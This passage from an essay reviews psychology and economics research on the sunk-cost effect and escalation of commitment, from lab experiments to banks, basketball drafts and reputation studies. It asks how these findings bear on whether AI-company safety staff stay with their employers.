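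This is strong evidence that the effect exists, because there was no good reason to refuse the swap, though about three-quarters of people made the right choice. Participants who tended to question their first intuition made the error less often, but Białek and colleagues found no such relationship in their version of Staw's case.

*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) found no responsibility effect when people decided whether to continue a project with real money, and no standard sunk-cost bias either. Daniel Friedman and colleagues got a similar result in 2007 with a computer game in which players sailed between islands and paid to dig for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

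Researchers have a similar disagreement about whether people use a product more when they have paid more for it. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold a water purifier to households at different prices and found no evidence that people who paid more used it more. Their experiment was much larger than the one at the theatre. Roth and colleagues object that the purifier lasts, so a household can leave it in the cupboard without wasting it, while an unused theatre ticket is worthless the next day. A year of someone's career is more like the ticket, because it can't be saved for later.

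How much weight to give such results is a matter of taste, but a reasonable reading is that real stakes weaken the effect without removing it.

### Time and effort

Almost all the research above is about money, but people at AI companies have mostly invested years of their time. Dilip Soman argued in 2001 that people are less prone to the sunk-cost effect with time than with money. Money can be saved and replaced, and people are used to adding it up, but hardly anyone keeps track of their hours. On this view, people correctly ignore the time they have put in, but only because they have lost track of it.

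In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Soman's studies with 821 Americans, using a plan that reviewers approved in advance. In one study, participants chose between a theatre ticket and a concert ticket after spending different amounts of either money or time on them. In another, they chose between projects, and some read that they had already put money or time into one of them. The figures below measure how strongly the choice depended on the version people read, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

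| Comparison | Soman | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets: cost in money or in time | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Project: some money spent or none | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Project: some time spent or none | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The last row is the most important because Soman found practically no effect of time already spent on a project, while the replication found one at least as large as the effect Soman found for money. The ticket study still showed a difference between time and money, though a smaller one.

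These results fit together if people notice that they have spent time on something but have a poor sense of how much. The project study compared some investment with none, while the ticket study compared larger and smaller ones. A researcher might feel much the same pull to continue after three years as after six. This is only a guess from two short scenarios, and it conflicts with an experiment by Pandey and Sharma, mentioned by Petrov and colleagues, in which time had an effect only above a certain amount.

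Soman had also reported that lessons on the economic value of time bring the effect back. Petrov and colleagues found no sign of this, but their online participants read a passage, while Soman's students attended a class, so the online participants may have learned less.

All these participants only imagined having spent the time. Cunha and Caldieraro (2009), in *Sunk-Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, had 69 students actually do some work, which was to find the best of five electronic gadgets by adding up four ratings for each. Half of the students saw whole numbers, and the others saw fractions such as 14/2 and 32/4 and took about 25 seconds longer. The best gadget scored 31. Students then learned that a new gadget scoring either 32 or 37 had become available, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to switch to it.

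When the new gadget was only slightly better, those who had worked through the fractions were less willing to switch (4.50, compared with 5.75). When it was much better, the extra work made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 137 students could take home a real pen. When the new pen was slightly better, 27% of those who had worked harder switched to it, compared with 67% of the others. When it was much better, about 73% of each group switched.

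Cunha and Caldieraro think that effort makes people value what they chose more highly, and the students who worked harder did report being more satisfied with their choice. If they are right, this small added value can tip a close decision toward the original choice but can't outweigh a much better alternative. Someone choosing between two safety jobs of nearly equal worth would lose little by making this mistake.

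However, the finding is fragile. Ross Otto failed to replicate it in three attempts in 2010, though Cunha and Caldieraro defended their account in a reply. The drop from 67% to 27% is also surprisingly large, given that the extra effort was looking at four pages of a booklet instead of one. Bogdanov et al. (2026), who study mental effort as a possible sunk cost, count only a handful of earlier experiments on investments other than money.

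*Effect of Cognitive Reflection on Escalation of Commitment* notes that experience seems to protect people from escalation when they have invested money, but that experienced inventors have continued with their ideas after a negative review. These inventors had invested mainly time and effort, as safety staff do. However, inventors are unusually persistent, and a few of them will turn out to have been right to continue.

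Together, these studies don't support the idea that people are immune to the sunk-cost effect when they invest time. They also don't show that ten years spent in a career affect decisions the same way as ten hours described in a questionnaire.

### Supervisors, banks and basketball teams

Researchers have looked for escalation in the records of real organizations, where experienced people make decisions that have consequences. These records are difficult to interpret because the decision-makers were not randomly assigned to their earlier choices.

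David Schoorman's 1988 study of 354 clerical workers in a large public-sector organization is the closest to an employee's judgement of an employer. Supervisors who had helped decide to hire or promote a worker, and had agreed with the decision, later rated that worker more highly than supervisors who had played no part. Those who had taken part but had wanted somebody else gave lower ratings. Familiarity alone can't explain the difference between supervisors who agreed and those who disagreed, because both groups had taken part in the decision.

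But supervisors may have seen real talent in the candidates they supported and real weaknesses in those they opposed. The ratings came from the same supervisors, so they can't show whether those judgements were right. Workers may also do better under a boss who wanted them. Schoorman's results fit the idea that people defend their earlier judgements, but they also fit the possibility that those judgements were sound.

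Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput used a more objective measure in their 1997 study, which followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. A bank that has lent to a struggling borrower has to decide when to accept that the loan won't be repaid. They found that banks set aside more for losses and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. This is what the responsibility effect might look like in practice, with the managers who had built up the loans slower to give up on them than their successors.

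However, new managers have their own reasons to write off loans quickly. They can blame the losses on their predecessors, and any later recovery will make them look good. A board might also replace its managers because it wants someone to clear out the bad loans. Separating escalation from these motives would require knowing how many of the troubled loans that the old managers had not written off were eventually repaid. Companies in general also tend to start closing operations after a chief executive's unplanned departure rather than before it, but the same doubts apply.

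Professional basketball offers better data because everyone can see how the players perform. National Basketball Association teams take turns picking new players in an annual draft, and early picks are valuable because each team has few of them. Once a player has joined, the pick is a sunk cost, so the coach should use whoever plays best.

In 1995, Staw and Ha Hoang examined 241 players from the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 NBA drafts. After controlling for scoring, other measures of performance, injuries, trades and position, they found that each later place in the draft was associated with up to 23 fewer minutes on court per season. At that upper figure, a difference of ten places would amount to just under three minutes a game over an 82-game season. First-round picks also stayed in the league about 3.3 years longer than second-round picks.

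Teams may keep playing early picks for reasons other than escalation. They pick these players early because they expect them to become good, so it can be sensible to keep giving them time. Early picks may also sell more tickets. When Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber re-examined the question in 1999 and controlled for such explanations, they still found escalation, but it was weaker.

In 2015, Michael Leeds, Eva Marikova Leeds and Akira Motomura instead compared players on either side of cut-offs in the draft, such as the end of the first round. The last player picked in the first round and the first player picked in the second should be about equally good, so a jump in playing time between them would suggest that teams care about the label. They found that players with the more prestigious label got no extra playing time. This is a cleaner test of whether being a first-round pick matters,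 but neighbouring picks also cost a team nearly the same, so it can't rule out a gradual effect across the whole draft.

The basketball research, like the laboratory research, began with a striking result that shrank as the tests improved. The basketball findings suggest that sunk costs have at most a modest influence on experienced professionals who get clear and frequent feedback. Safety staff get much less of this feedback. A coach sees the score every few days, whereas a researcher may never find out whether their advice made an AI model safer.

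### Whole organizations

Some decisions are too large and too rare to study statistically. In 1993, Jerry Ross and Barry Staw published a case study of the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York. In 1966, the local electricity company expected the plant to cost about $75 million. By the time the company agreed to give it up in 1989, it had cost more than $5 billion and had never operated commercially.

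Ross and Staw traced how the reasons for continuing changed. The plant looked like a good investment at first. As costs rose and opposition grew, the company's leaders had their own judgement to defend, and later the company's finances and place in the industry depended on the project. By then, abandoning the plant could have ruined the company unless the state let it recover the money from customers. The eventual agreement with New York included higher electricity prices.

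That makes Shoreham a weak example of people irrationally honouring a sunk cost. If regulators will let a company charge customers for a finished plant but perhaps not for an abandoned one, finishing it may be the best choice for the company even when it is a waste for everybody else. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that gave the "Concorde fallacy" its name, is also a weak example. The British government privately thought it a commercial disaster, but legal and political obligations made it very hard for either Britain or France to withdraw. Case studies can show how such pressures build up over years, which a half-hour experiment cannot, but they can't show how much each pressure contributed.

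A later review by Sleesman, Anna Lennard, Gerry McNamara and Donald Conlon covered research on escalation in many settings, from government programmes to climbers on Mount Everest. Sleesman summarised the review in *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* and identified positivity as the factor that appeared most consistently. One study described an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade despite complaints, rising death rates and outside investigations. The hospital's culture prized optimism, and employees focused on good feedback and dismissed signs of failure.

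Other studies in the review concern chief executives and founders. Chief executives tend to persist with failing strategies, and their managers often go along because they are afraid to disagree openly. Outside analysts make this worse by praising the chief executive's boldness. Founders are particularly reluctant to close a company they see as part of themselves.

In Staw's case, participants received the bad news in full and decided alone what to do about it. These findings add that in an organization, the news has to pass through people who may soften it, so a leader can persist without ever seeing how bad things are. An employee of an AI company could be in the same position if colleagues are more willing to share good news about the company's safety work than bad.

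It is hard to say how common this is. Researchers choose cases like the hospital because they ended badly, and an optimistic organization that came through a bad period is much less likely to be studied. To find out whether optimism makes failure more likely, researchers would have to follow both kinds of organization from the start.

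## Why do people who made a choice keep backing it?

Psychologists and economists offer six main explanations for why people keep backing a choice after bad news, and several may be true at once. The explanations make different predictions about who will hold on longest, so researchers can test them. Only some imply that holding on is a mistake.

### Self-justification

Staw's own explanation was self-justification, the motive to show oneself or others that an earlier decision was right. Bad news suggests that the decision was poor, which is unpleasant for people who consider themselves good judges. Stopping would confirm the failure, while investing more lets them hope that the project will recover and prove them right. People who inherited the project have no decision of their own to defend, so self-justification predicts that they will invest less after bad results than people who chose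 it, with little or no difference after good results. It also predicts that an employee who picked a company for its mission will become more attached to the company when the choice starts to look like a mistake.

Each new piece of bad news renews people's need to justify their choice but also makes the choice harder to justify. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018) extended the story of the radar-proof plane to five funding decisions, and 110 students could abandon the project at any of the last four. The estimated chance of continuing fell from 98% at the first of those four to 68% at the last. The students also grew angrier and less confident, and those who lost confidence were more likely to stop at the next decision. All the students had made the first investment themselves, so the study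 can't show that a need to justify it kept them going.

### The trouble with cognitive dissonance

The idea of self-justification comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and they try to remove the conflict. They can't undo an action, so they often change the belief.

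The most common test is the induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers get people to argue against their own opinion and then measure whether that opinion has changed. Early versions offered a small or a large reward. Later versions varied how free people felt to refuse, because someone who argues freely can't blame the experimenter and should feel more need to change their mind. Free choice has the same role in Staw's experiment.

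*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. Experimenters told one group to write them and reminded the other that taking part was voluntary. A third group suggested other policies for the university to consider. Higher figures in the table mean more freedom, support or conflict.

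| Group | Felt free to refuse | Support for the unpopular policy | Felt conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded of their choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| Argued for it, simply instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

The reminder made people feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. The first two groups differed by −0.03 standard deviations, and the margin of error (−0.10 to 0.04) is consistent with only a tiny effect of choice. Arguing for the policy made people somewhat more favourable to it, by 0.26 standard deviations, whether or not they felt free. That could be a kind of dissonance that doesn't depend on choice, or people may have found their own arguments persuasive.

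Critics replied that even the low-choice group felt moderately free, so perhaps both groups experienced dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered that the low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, yet the researchers still reported support for the theory. Most earlier studies were also very small. The 1983 experiment that the laboratories used as their model had ten people per group and reported an implausibly large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. Sleegers and colleagues accept that one failed design doesn't refute the whole theory.

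The result removes much of the support for the idea that free choice creates a need for justification. It doesn't test escalation directly, because students who argue for higher fees haven't made an investment that went wrong. But it suggests another reading of Staw's experiment, in which only the choosers had to explain the first decision in writing. Perhaps the writing made them favour their division more. If so, an employee who writes in defence of a company may come to believe in it a little more, even if writing was a manager's idea.

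### A formal model of rationalization

Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, turned self-justification into a mathematical model, which makes clear when it should affect a decision. A person takes a first action a₁, learns the state of the world s, and then takes a second action a₂. The function u measures what the person really values. The person can also adopt a rationale v, meaning another view of what things are worth that they could plausibly hold. At the second step, they choose the action and the rationale together to maximize

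(1 − γ) × u(a₁, a₂, s) + γ × [v(a₁, a₂, s) − M(v, s)].

M(v, s) is the best result the person could have achieved with any available combination of first and second actions, given what they now know and judged by the same rationale. The bracket is zero if their whole course of action looks right under v, and negative if it looks like a mistake. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person cares about having been right. At γ = 0 they ignore sunk costs, as they should under standard theory.

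Suppose Bob pays $100 for a basketball ticket, and there is a snowstorm on the day of the game. The game is worth $180 to him, and driving through the storm would be as bad as losing $200. He can persuade himself that the game is worth anything up to $400.

- If he stays at home, he has lost $100. No view of basketball makes it right to buy a ticket and not use it, so the bracket is −100 at best, and the total is −100.
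- If he goes, he really gets 180 − 200 − 100 = −120. But if he convinces himself that the game is worth at least $300, buying the ticket and going looks right. The bracket is then zero, and the total is −120 × (1 − γ).

Bob goes when 120 × (1 − γ) < 100, which means γ > 1/6. If the ticket cost p dollars, he goes when γ > 20 ÷ (20 + p). He would need a γ above one half to go out in the storm with a $20 ticket, and he would never go with a free one.

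The model also predicts that people will cut their losses when the value of what they chose isn't open to interpretation. If Bob had spent the $100 on a financial option, and exercising it would lose him another $20, he would let it expire, because he couldn't rationalize a loss of $120 as better than a loss of $100. Influence over AI safety is much harder to measure than money, so an employee who made a poor choice of company can easily overrate their influence there and stay for that reason.

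The distortion can also work in the other direction. Eyster and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, people who invested too much or too little at first will keep making the same mistake. Critics of AI companies may therefore have past choices to defend too. For example, we would expect a researcher who wrongly turned down a job at one of these companies to later underrate what its safety staff achieve.

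Some evidence fits the model. When Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann asked people for an estimate, gave them new information and asked again, the second answers stayed too close to the first. But the model doesn't predict how large γ is. It also assumes that people judge the past with hindsight, so a sensible gamble that failed counts as a mistake. People who can forgive themselves for reasonable bets would have less to rationalize.

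### Reading the evidence favourably

Most managers also have forecasts and expert opinions to consult before they put more money into a failing project. If they seek out favourable reports, or find them more convincing than unfavourable ones, the project will look healthier than it is and they will invest more. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt ran four experiments based on Staw's case, testing separately how people search for information and how they evaluate it.

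The main evidence for a biased search for information was a 1987 study by Edward Conlon and Judi McLean Parks, in which people whose own project had failed preferred reports about the past to forecasts. The study had only 12 people per group. The most popular report also explained why earlier projects had succeeded or failed. That would help anyone decide what to do next, so preferring it may not have been a sign of bias.

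Schultze and colleagues used larger groups and better materials and found no such bias toward supportive information. In one experiment, people whose own choice had failed asked for a report defending that choice 39% of the time, compared with 46% in the other groups. In another, 204 people could read up to six of twelve expert reports, half of which advised against further funding. To raise the pressure, the researchers told people who had made the original choice that their photograph and decisions would feature at a scientific conference. These people still read about as many unfavourable reports as favourable ones, but they then gave the failing division €10.0 million of the available €20 million, while people who had inherited the choice gave €8.6 million.

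The bias appeared in how people judged what they read. In the third experiment, 164 people picked four reports and rated each one's credibility, relevance and expertise. Compared with neutral readers' ratings, choosers' ratings leaned 0.40 points on an 11-point scale towards the reports that favoured investing, while inheritors' ratings didn't lean either way. Controlling for these ratings reduced the link between responsibility and investment by about a third. The reduction was similar in a fourth experiment, in which everyone read the same four reports. People in that experiment also invested more when the favourable reports were well argued, so they weren't just inventing reasons for a decision they had already made.

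It is less clear which group was biased. In the fourth experiment, choosers rated the reports much as neutral readers had, while inheritors leaned towards withdrawal. Schultze and colleagues think their neutral readers may have rated the negative reports slightly too favourably, and correcting for this makes the two experiments' results consistent. Without the correction, the inheritors were the biased group, although escalation researchers usually treat inheritors as impartial.

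This explanation predicts that an employee will read the company's critics as readily as an outsider would, but find them less convincing. An employee who has read all the criticism may believe they have judged it fairly.

### Trying to win back a loss

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so people who are already losing may take risks to get back to even. Bad news makes past spending feel like a loss. Stopping would make that loss certain, while continuing offers a chance to erase it.

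Suppose a loss of x feels like −√x and a gain of x feels like √x. A manager has spent $50 million and can spend another $50 million for a 40% chance of getting $100 million back.

- Stop: −√50 = −7.1
- Continue: 0.6 × (−√100) + 0.4 × 0 = −6.0

Continuing feels better than stopping, even though the average total loss is $60 million instead of $50 million. A manager who ignored the $50 million already lost would see a 40% chance of gaining $50 million and a 60% chance of losing the same amount. The subjective value of that gamble is −1.4, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so this manager would stop.

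If the theory is right, people should invest more when the same outcomes are presented as losses instead of gains. Robert Rutledge found this in 1995 with groups of three who made an imaginary business decision. Responsibility also had a larger effect when the groups read about losses. In 1994, David Schoorman and colleagues found that wording mattered only when people knew little about the background. The best test is the third real-money poker experiment in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, where players who saw their results as losses continued more often than those who saw them as gains.

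Prospect theory alone doesn't explain why it matters who made the first decision. Glen Whyte suggested in 1986 that only the people who made that decision experience the earlier spending as their own loss. Marius Guenzel's 2021 study of corporate takeovers fits either Whyte's explanation or self-justification. When events after the decision made an acquisition cost more than expected, the buyer was less willing to sell the business later. The effect was much weaker once the chief executive who had led the acquisition stepped down. The company had lost the same amount whoever ran it, so the loss mattered mostly to the person who had made the deal.

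Whether a loss has been settled may also matter. Alex Imas found in 2016 that people take more risks after a loss on paper but fewer after they have settled it. An employee who has gained little influence after years of work can think of the loss as provisional until they resign. Prospect theory predicts that they will stay for a small chance of decisive influence instead of accepting a modest but safer role elsewhere.

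### Nearness to completion

People may continue because the project is nearly finished. When bad news comes late, the remaining work looks small compared with the goal. Past spending usually rises with progress, so its apparent effect on the decision may actually come from being close to completion.

Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the effects of spending and progress in 1993 by varying the two independently. Hoelzl and Loewenstein (2005) report in *Wearing out your shoes to prevent someone else from stepping into them* that this study and two later ones found robust effects of completion and no effect of sunk costs. This seriously challenges the story of the radar-proof plane as evidence for a sunk-cost effect, because the plane was nearly finished. But completion can't be the whole explanation of the sunk-cost effect, because the people who worked for a lottery and then refused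 to swap it for a better one had nothing left to finish.

People can also stop too early. In a 1979 experiment by Joel Brockner and colleagues, players watched a counter climb towards 500 and paid one cent per tick, knowing that they would win $2 when it reached a random number. Each tick was more likely to win than the one before because fewer numbers were left, so players had more and more reason to continue. Researchers first saw the players who carried on as trapped. In 1995 Chip Heath pointed out that quitting partway was harder to justify. He suggested that players quit because people set themselves a budget and stop when they reach it.

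A career in AI safety has no fixed end, but some employees expect the decisive systems to arrive soon. If people stay committed because they feel close to finishing, these employees will find it hard to leave whether they joined last month or six years ago.

### Anticipated regret

The explanations so far mostly concern what people have already done or spent. People may also continue because they imagine blaming themselves if they stop and the project then recovers. If so, people who expect to regret withdrawing should persist more, whether or not they started the project.

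*The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment* (Wong and Kwong, 2007) reports four studies in which people escalated more when withdrawing carried a greater possibility of regret and when they expected more regret on balance. Both effects were in addition to the effect of responsibility.

Hoelzl and Loewenstein tested the same idea with real money. Their game used a cage with one red marble, worth $7, and 99 worthless brown ones. After 20 practice draws, players could keep the $5 they had earned or pay 10 cents each for up to 50 more draws. Some knew they would find out what would have happened if they had continued, and some knew that another person could take over where they stopped. Players in both situations kept drawing for longer. Playing on was worth $5.91 on average, so fear of regret pushed them towards the better decision.

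An employee who resigns will see what the company does next, and somebody else will probably take the job. If anticipated regret affects the decision, employees should find it harder to leave when they expect to watch a less careful successor do the work. Such a successor might also do real harm, which is a good reason to stay regardless of the employee's feelings.

### Liking the option from the start

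People who made a choice may keep backing it because they liked it more than others did from the start. Bad news makes them less enthusiastic, but they started from a higher level, so they remain keener. This explanation doesn't require them to feel responsible, uncomfortable or afraid of regret.

Prior preferences could produce a responsibility effect even if responsibility itself had no influence on investment. Suppose half of all participants favour Consumer Products and half favour Industrial Products. After bad news, people who originally favoured the failing division give it $11 million, and people who favoured the other one give it $7 million. The choosers all favoured the division they chose, so they average $11 million. Only half of the inheritors favoured the division they inherited, so they average $9 million. The $2 million gap, similar in size to those that Schultze and colleagues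 observed, comes entirely from the groups' different preferences.

People may keep backing a choice because they are responsible for it or because they preferred that option from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers can compare people who made a choice with people who inherited it but would have chosen the same option. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments that made this comparison, one on reinvestment and one on sticking with a strategy for a task. Those who inherited a choice they favoured invested about as much in it as those who had made it, and persisted about as long. Responsibility made no further difference once the researchers had controlled for preference.

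Later evidence is less one-sided. Sleesman and colleagues' meta-analysis found that the effect of preference was too small to account for the effect of responsibility. They also compared studies in which participants really made the first decision with studies that only told participants they had made it. Preference should lead to more escalation when the decision is real, because everyone gets the option they like, but escalation was no stronger in those studies. However, *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that a real decision should also increase responsibility, so the result is just as much a problem for that explanation. In the poker experiments, responsibility still mattered after a rough correction for preference.

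In a 1956 study of cognitive dissonance, Jack Brehm found that people like an item more after choosing it. Critics later showed that the choice may only reveal which item they already preferred. Ayala Arad redesigned the experiment in 2013 to avoid this problem, and choosing an item still seemed to make people rate it more highly and more likely to choose it again.

In the preregistered replication of Staw's study, participants who had chosen a division gave it more money than those who had inherited the choice, even when the division was successful. This result fits the preference account better than its rivals. Self-justification and the rationalization model don't predict a gap after success, because there is no mistake to justify. Preference probably explains a large part of the responsibility effect in business scenarios like Staw's, and the act of choosing explains a smaller part.

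Preference is likely to matter even more for safety staff. Students in an experiment may like Consumer Products only slightly, whereas people who join a company for its mission have often believed in it for years. The preference account predicts that these employees will stay longer after bad news than colleagues who came for the salary, even if they feel no need to defend their decision. Whether staying is a mistake depends on how good their original reasons were.

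It would be hard to measure how much joining a company adds to people's commitment to it, because almost nobody inherits a job the way a manager can inherit a project someone else started. The closest comparison might be between employees and equally enthusiastic applicants whom the company turned down. If the employees later thought better of the company, joining might have changed their judgement, but the difference could also arise because employees know more about the company or because rejected applicants resent it. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether mission-driven staff who stay loyal after a bad year are justifying their choice or still hold the belief that led them to make it.

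## Do a good cause and an audience make it harder to stop?

People who work for a cause usually care about it, whereas the students in Staw's experiment had no particular reason to care about home appliances. Other people also watch what they do, and their colleagues may have made sacrifices for the same cause. Experiments suggest that each of these can make a failing project harder to drop. The evidence is strongest for other people's sacrifices, while the evidence on good causes comes mainly from one paper. For audiences, there is clearer evidence that observers reward persistence than that people persist to earn the reward.

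### Projects that aim to help others

In the most direct comparison, Rebecca Schaumberg and Scott Wiltermuth found in 2014 that people escalate more when a failing project is meant to help others in need than when it is meant to benefit themselves. They attribute this to people's desire to see themselves as moral. This is a form of self-justification in which people defend their character instead of their competence. A manager who closes an unprofitable product line may feel like a poor forecaster, but ending a programme for people in need can feel like abandoning them.

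D.A.R.E., an American programme that sent police officers into schools to warn children about drugs, may be a real-world example. It kept receiving large amounts of money into the 2010s, although research since the 1990s had suggested that it didn't work. But the programme may also have lasted because it was popular.

The laboratory result also has a simpler possible explanation. Helping people in need may be worth more to the person deciding, so a small chance of success justifies more spending. To rule this out, researchers have to change how much people need to feel moral while keeping the project the same. Schaumberg and Wiltermuth report evidence that the wish to feel moral explains the difference, but apparently no independent team has repeated their comparison.

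If they are right, safety staff who joined a company for its mission should find it harder to leave after bad news than colleagues who came for the salary. But the preference account predicts the same, so observing this wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

### When continuing harms somebody

Work for a good cause can also do harm. In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) tested whether past investment makes people more willing to continue a harmful project that has lost its purpose. In one story, the participant is developing a cure for a painful disease, using tests that kill monkeys. Another firm then starts selling a better and cheaper cure. Some participants read that they had already killed 900 monkeys and needed to kill 100 more to finish. Others read that they hadn't started and would need to kill 100 in total.

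In a second story, building a highway meant bulldozing people's homes. Each story also had a harmless version, with farmed pine trees instead of monkeys or empty government land instead of homes. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much past investment raised people's willingness to continue.

| Story | Participants | Harmful version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 391 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
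| Highway | 518 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The effect of past investment was larger in the harmful versions, although one might expect the harm to cancel it. The difference between versions was statistically significant only for the highway (p = 0.019, compared with 0.079 for the cure). Meyers and colleagues are cautious about this finding because laboratory monkeys may cost more than pine trees, so people in the harmful version may also have lost more money.

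Another 683 people rated how morally acceptable it would be to continue. They found it more acceptable when most of the harm was already done, by 0.36 standard deviations for the cure and 0.31 for the highway. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people adjust their moral views to fit what they have done. But participants may have thought the extra harm was comparatively small, since killing 100 monkeys after 900 adds only a ninth to the total, while for someone who hasn't started, those 100 deaths are all the harm. The project was also 90% complete, so some may just have wanted to finish it. Across the experiments, the researchers excluded about a third of recruits because they failed comprehension questions.

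A year later, *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) reported nearly the opposite. It used everyday stories, such as taking a niece and nephew to the cinema with $50 tickets or free vouchers. In one version the film was boring, and in the other it terrified one of the children. Two experiments had 130 people each. In the first, having paid made less difference to whether people would stay when staying would harm someone, but the second found no such reduction.

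The third experiment had 181 participants and used only the stories that had worked best. People were more willing to continue when they had already paid, by 9.8 points out of 100 in the harmless stories and 4.3 points in the harmful ones. A Bayesian test, which weighs two hypotheses against each other, favoured by about 28 to 1 the hypothesis that having paid had a smaller effect in the harmful stories. However, the difference narrowly missed significance in a conventional test (p = 0.067).

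The two sets of stories differ in when the harm begins, which might explain the conflict. The researcher in the first story has already killed 900 monkeys. The person at the cinema has only spent money and learns about the harm afterwards. Perhaps people are reluctant to start harming others but find it easier to continue once they have done a lot of harm. Testing this guess would require an experiment that varied when the harm began.

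If the guess is right, safety staff may find it easier to refuse when their company asks for something new that they consider harmful than to object to a risk they accepted from the start, such as the work speeding up dangerous technology. In the first case they are more like the person at the cinema, and in the second more like the researcher.

### Defending a policy against opponents

In 1979, Frederick Fox and Barry Staw ran a simulation in which business students played administrators whose policy was going badly. The students' jobs were either secure or insecure, and their policy met either strong or weak resistance. Students who had insecure jobs and faced strong resistance were the most committed to the failing policy. Fox and Staw explained the result by arguing that people justify themselves to others as well as to themselves. An administrator who has pushed a policy through against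 opposition can't drop it without admitting that the opponents were right, and that admission is riskiest for someone who might lose their job.

If so, criticism can make people defend a policy harder. A safety researcher who has spent years defending their employer to sceptical friends may find it more embarrassing to change their mind than one who never discussed their employer. But this finding comes from a single simulation with students, and a later meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found that public evaluation of a decision had little effect on escalation.

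### Why observers trust people who persist

If other people think well of those who persist, persisting may be a sensible way to build a reputation. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner tested this in three preregistered experiments in *Staying the Course* (2021). They recruited 3,888 people and analysed the answers of 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

In the first experiment, 429 people read about a chief executive facing much the same choice as in the story of the radar-proof plane. They rated an executive who finished the product about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence than one who cut the company's losses. The difference in perceived ability was smaller (0.18) and not quite significant. Participants also thought the executive who persisted was funnier (0.29), so some of the effect may be a general good impression rather than trust in particular.

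The other two experiments used a trust game with real money. An observer receives a small sum and can send any part of it to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player decides how much to return. In the second experiment, 602 observers first learned whether the other player had chosen to finish the inferior product or stop. The researchers had invented this player and assigned the choice at random. In the third, 1,589 people made the product decision themselves and then chose what share of the tripled money to return.

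| | Chose to persist | Chose to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their money that observers sent | 60% | 47% |
| Share of the tripled money that players returned | 35% | 31% |
| Observer's return on each dollar sent | $1.05 | $0.93 |

The last row multiplies the share returned by three. On average, an observer would make a small profit by trusting someone who persisted and a small loss by trusting someone who stopped, so observers were right to trust the first group more. But persistence only weakly predicts how much any one person will return. The difference in the shares returned was 0.19 standard deviations, so someone who persisted would return more than someone who stopped only about 55% of the time.

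This reward changes what counts as a sensible decision. The standard rule compares only V, the expected return from continuing, with W, the return from the best alternative. If R is what a reputation for persistence is worth to the person deciding, continuing is better for them when

V + R > W.

Suppose finishing a project will return two units and the best alternative will return three. Someone who gains more than one unit from looking dependable is better off finishing. Because looking dependable is a future benefit, they aren't making a mistake about sunk costs. But they alone get that benefit, and the lost unit may come out of their employer's budget or reduce what the cause achieves. For safety staff, this would be another conflict of interest, like owning shares in the company.

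### Is the reward for honouring sunk costs?

Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, added a condition in which nobody had spent anything yet, which ruled out the possibility that observers simply admire people who build things. In one study, 390 people read about the radar-proof plane and rated the chief executive's competence from 1 to 5.

| | Invests $1 million in the plane | Doesn't invest |
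|---|---|---|
| $10 million already spent | 4.08 | 3.46 |
| Nothing spent yet | 3.63 | 3.98 |

Observers thought investing was the more competent choice only when the company had already spent money. The pattern was similar for a governor deciding whether to complete a $40 billion infrastructure project, and participants said they were more likely to vote for the governor who completed it. So observers reward people for something connected with past spending, but because both projects were 90% complete, that could be either loyalty to a commitment or simply finishing a project.

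The two sets of results also conflict on perceived competence. The gap was 0.80 standard deviations in Umphres's study but only 0.18 for ability in the first trust experiment, although the stories were similar. The questions were worded differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. The same small group of researchers did all this work, so an independent replication would be valuable.

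It is also unclear whether safety staff would get the same reward. The observers were members of the public judging strangers, and most of the projects were commercial. A safety researcher may have one audience inside the company that values loyalty and another outside it that would respect a resignation.

### Do people persist for the sake of an audience?

If people persist to impress others, they should persist more when others are watching. In the third trust experiment, some players knew that an observer would see their decision and could send them more or less money because of it. Others knew that their decision would stay private. Dorison and colleagues detected no difference in how often the two groups persisted. The odds of persisting were 1.05 times as high in public, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 1.32, so a large effect is unlikely.

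Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they follow them even in private. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and the result would be the same if people persisted for reasons unrelated to reputation.

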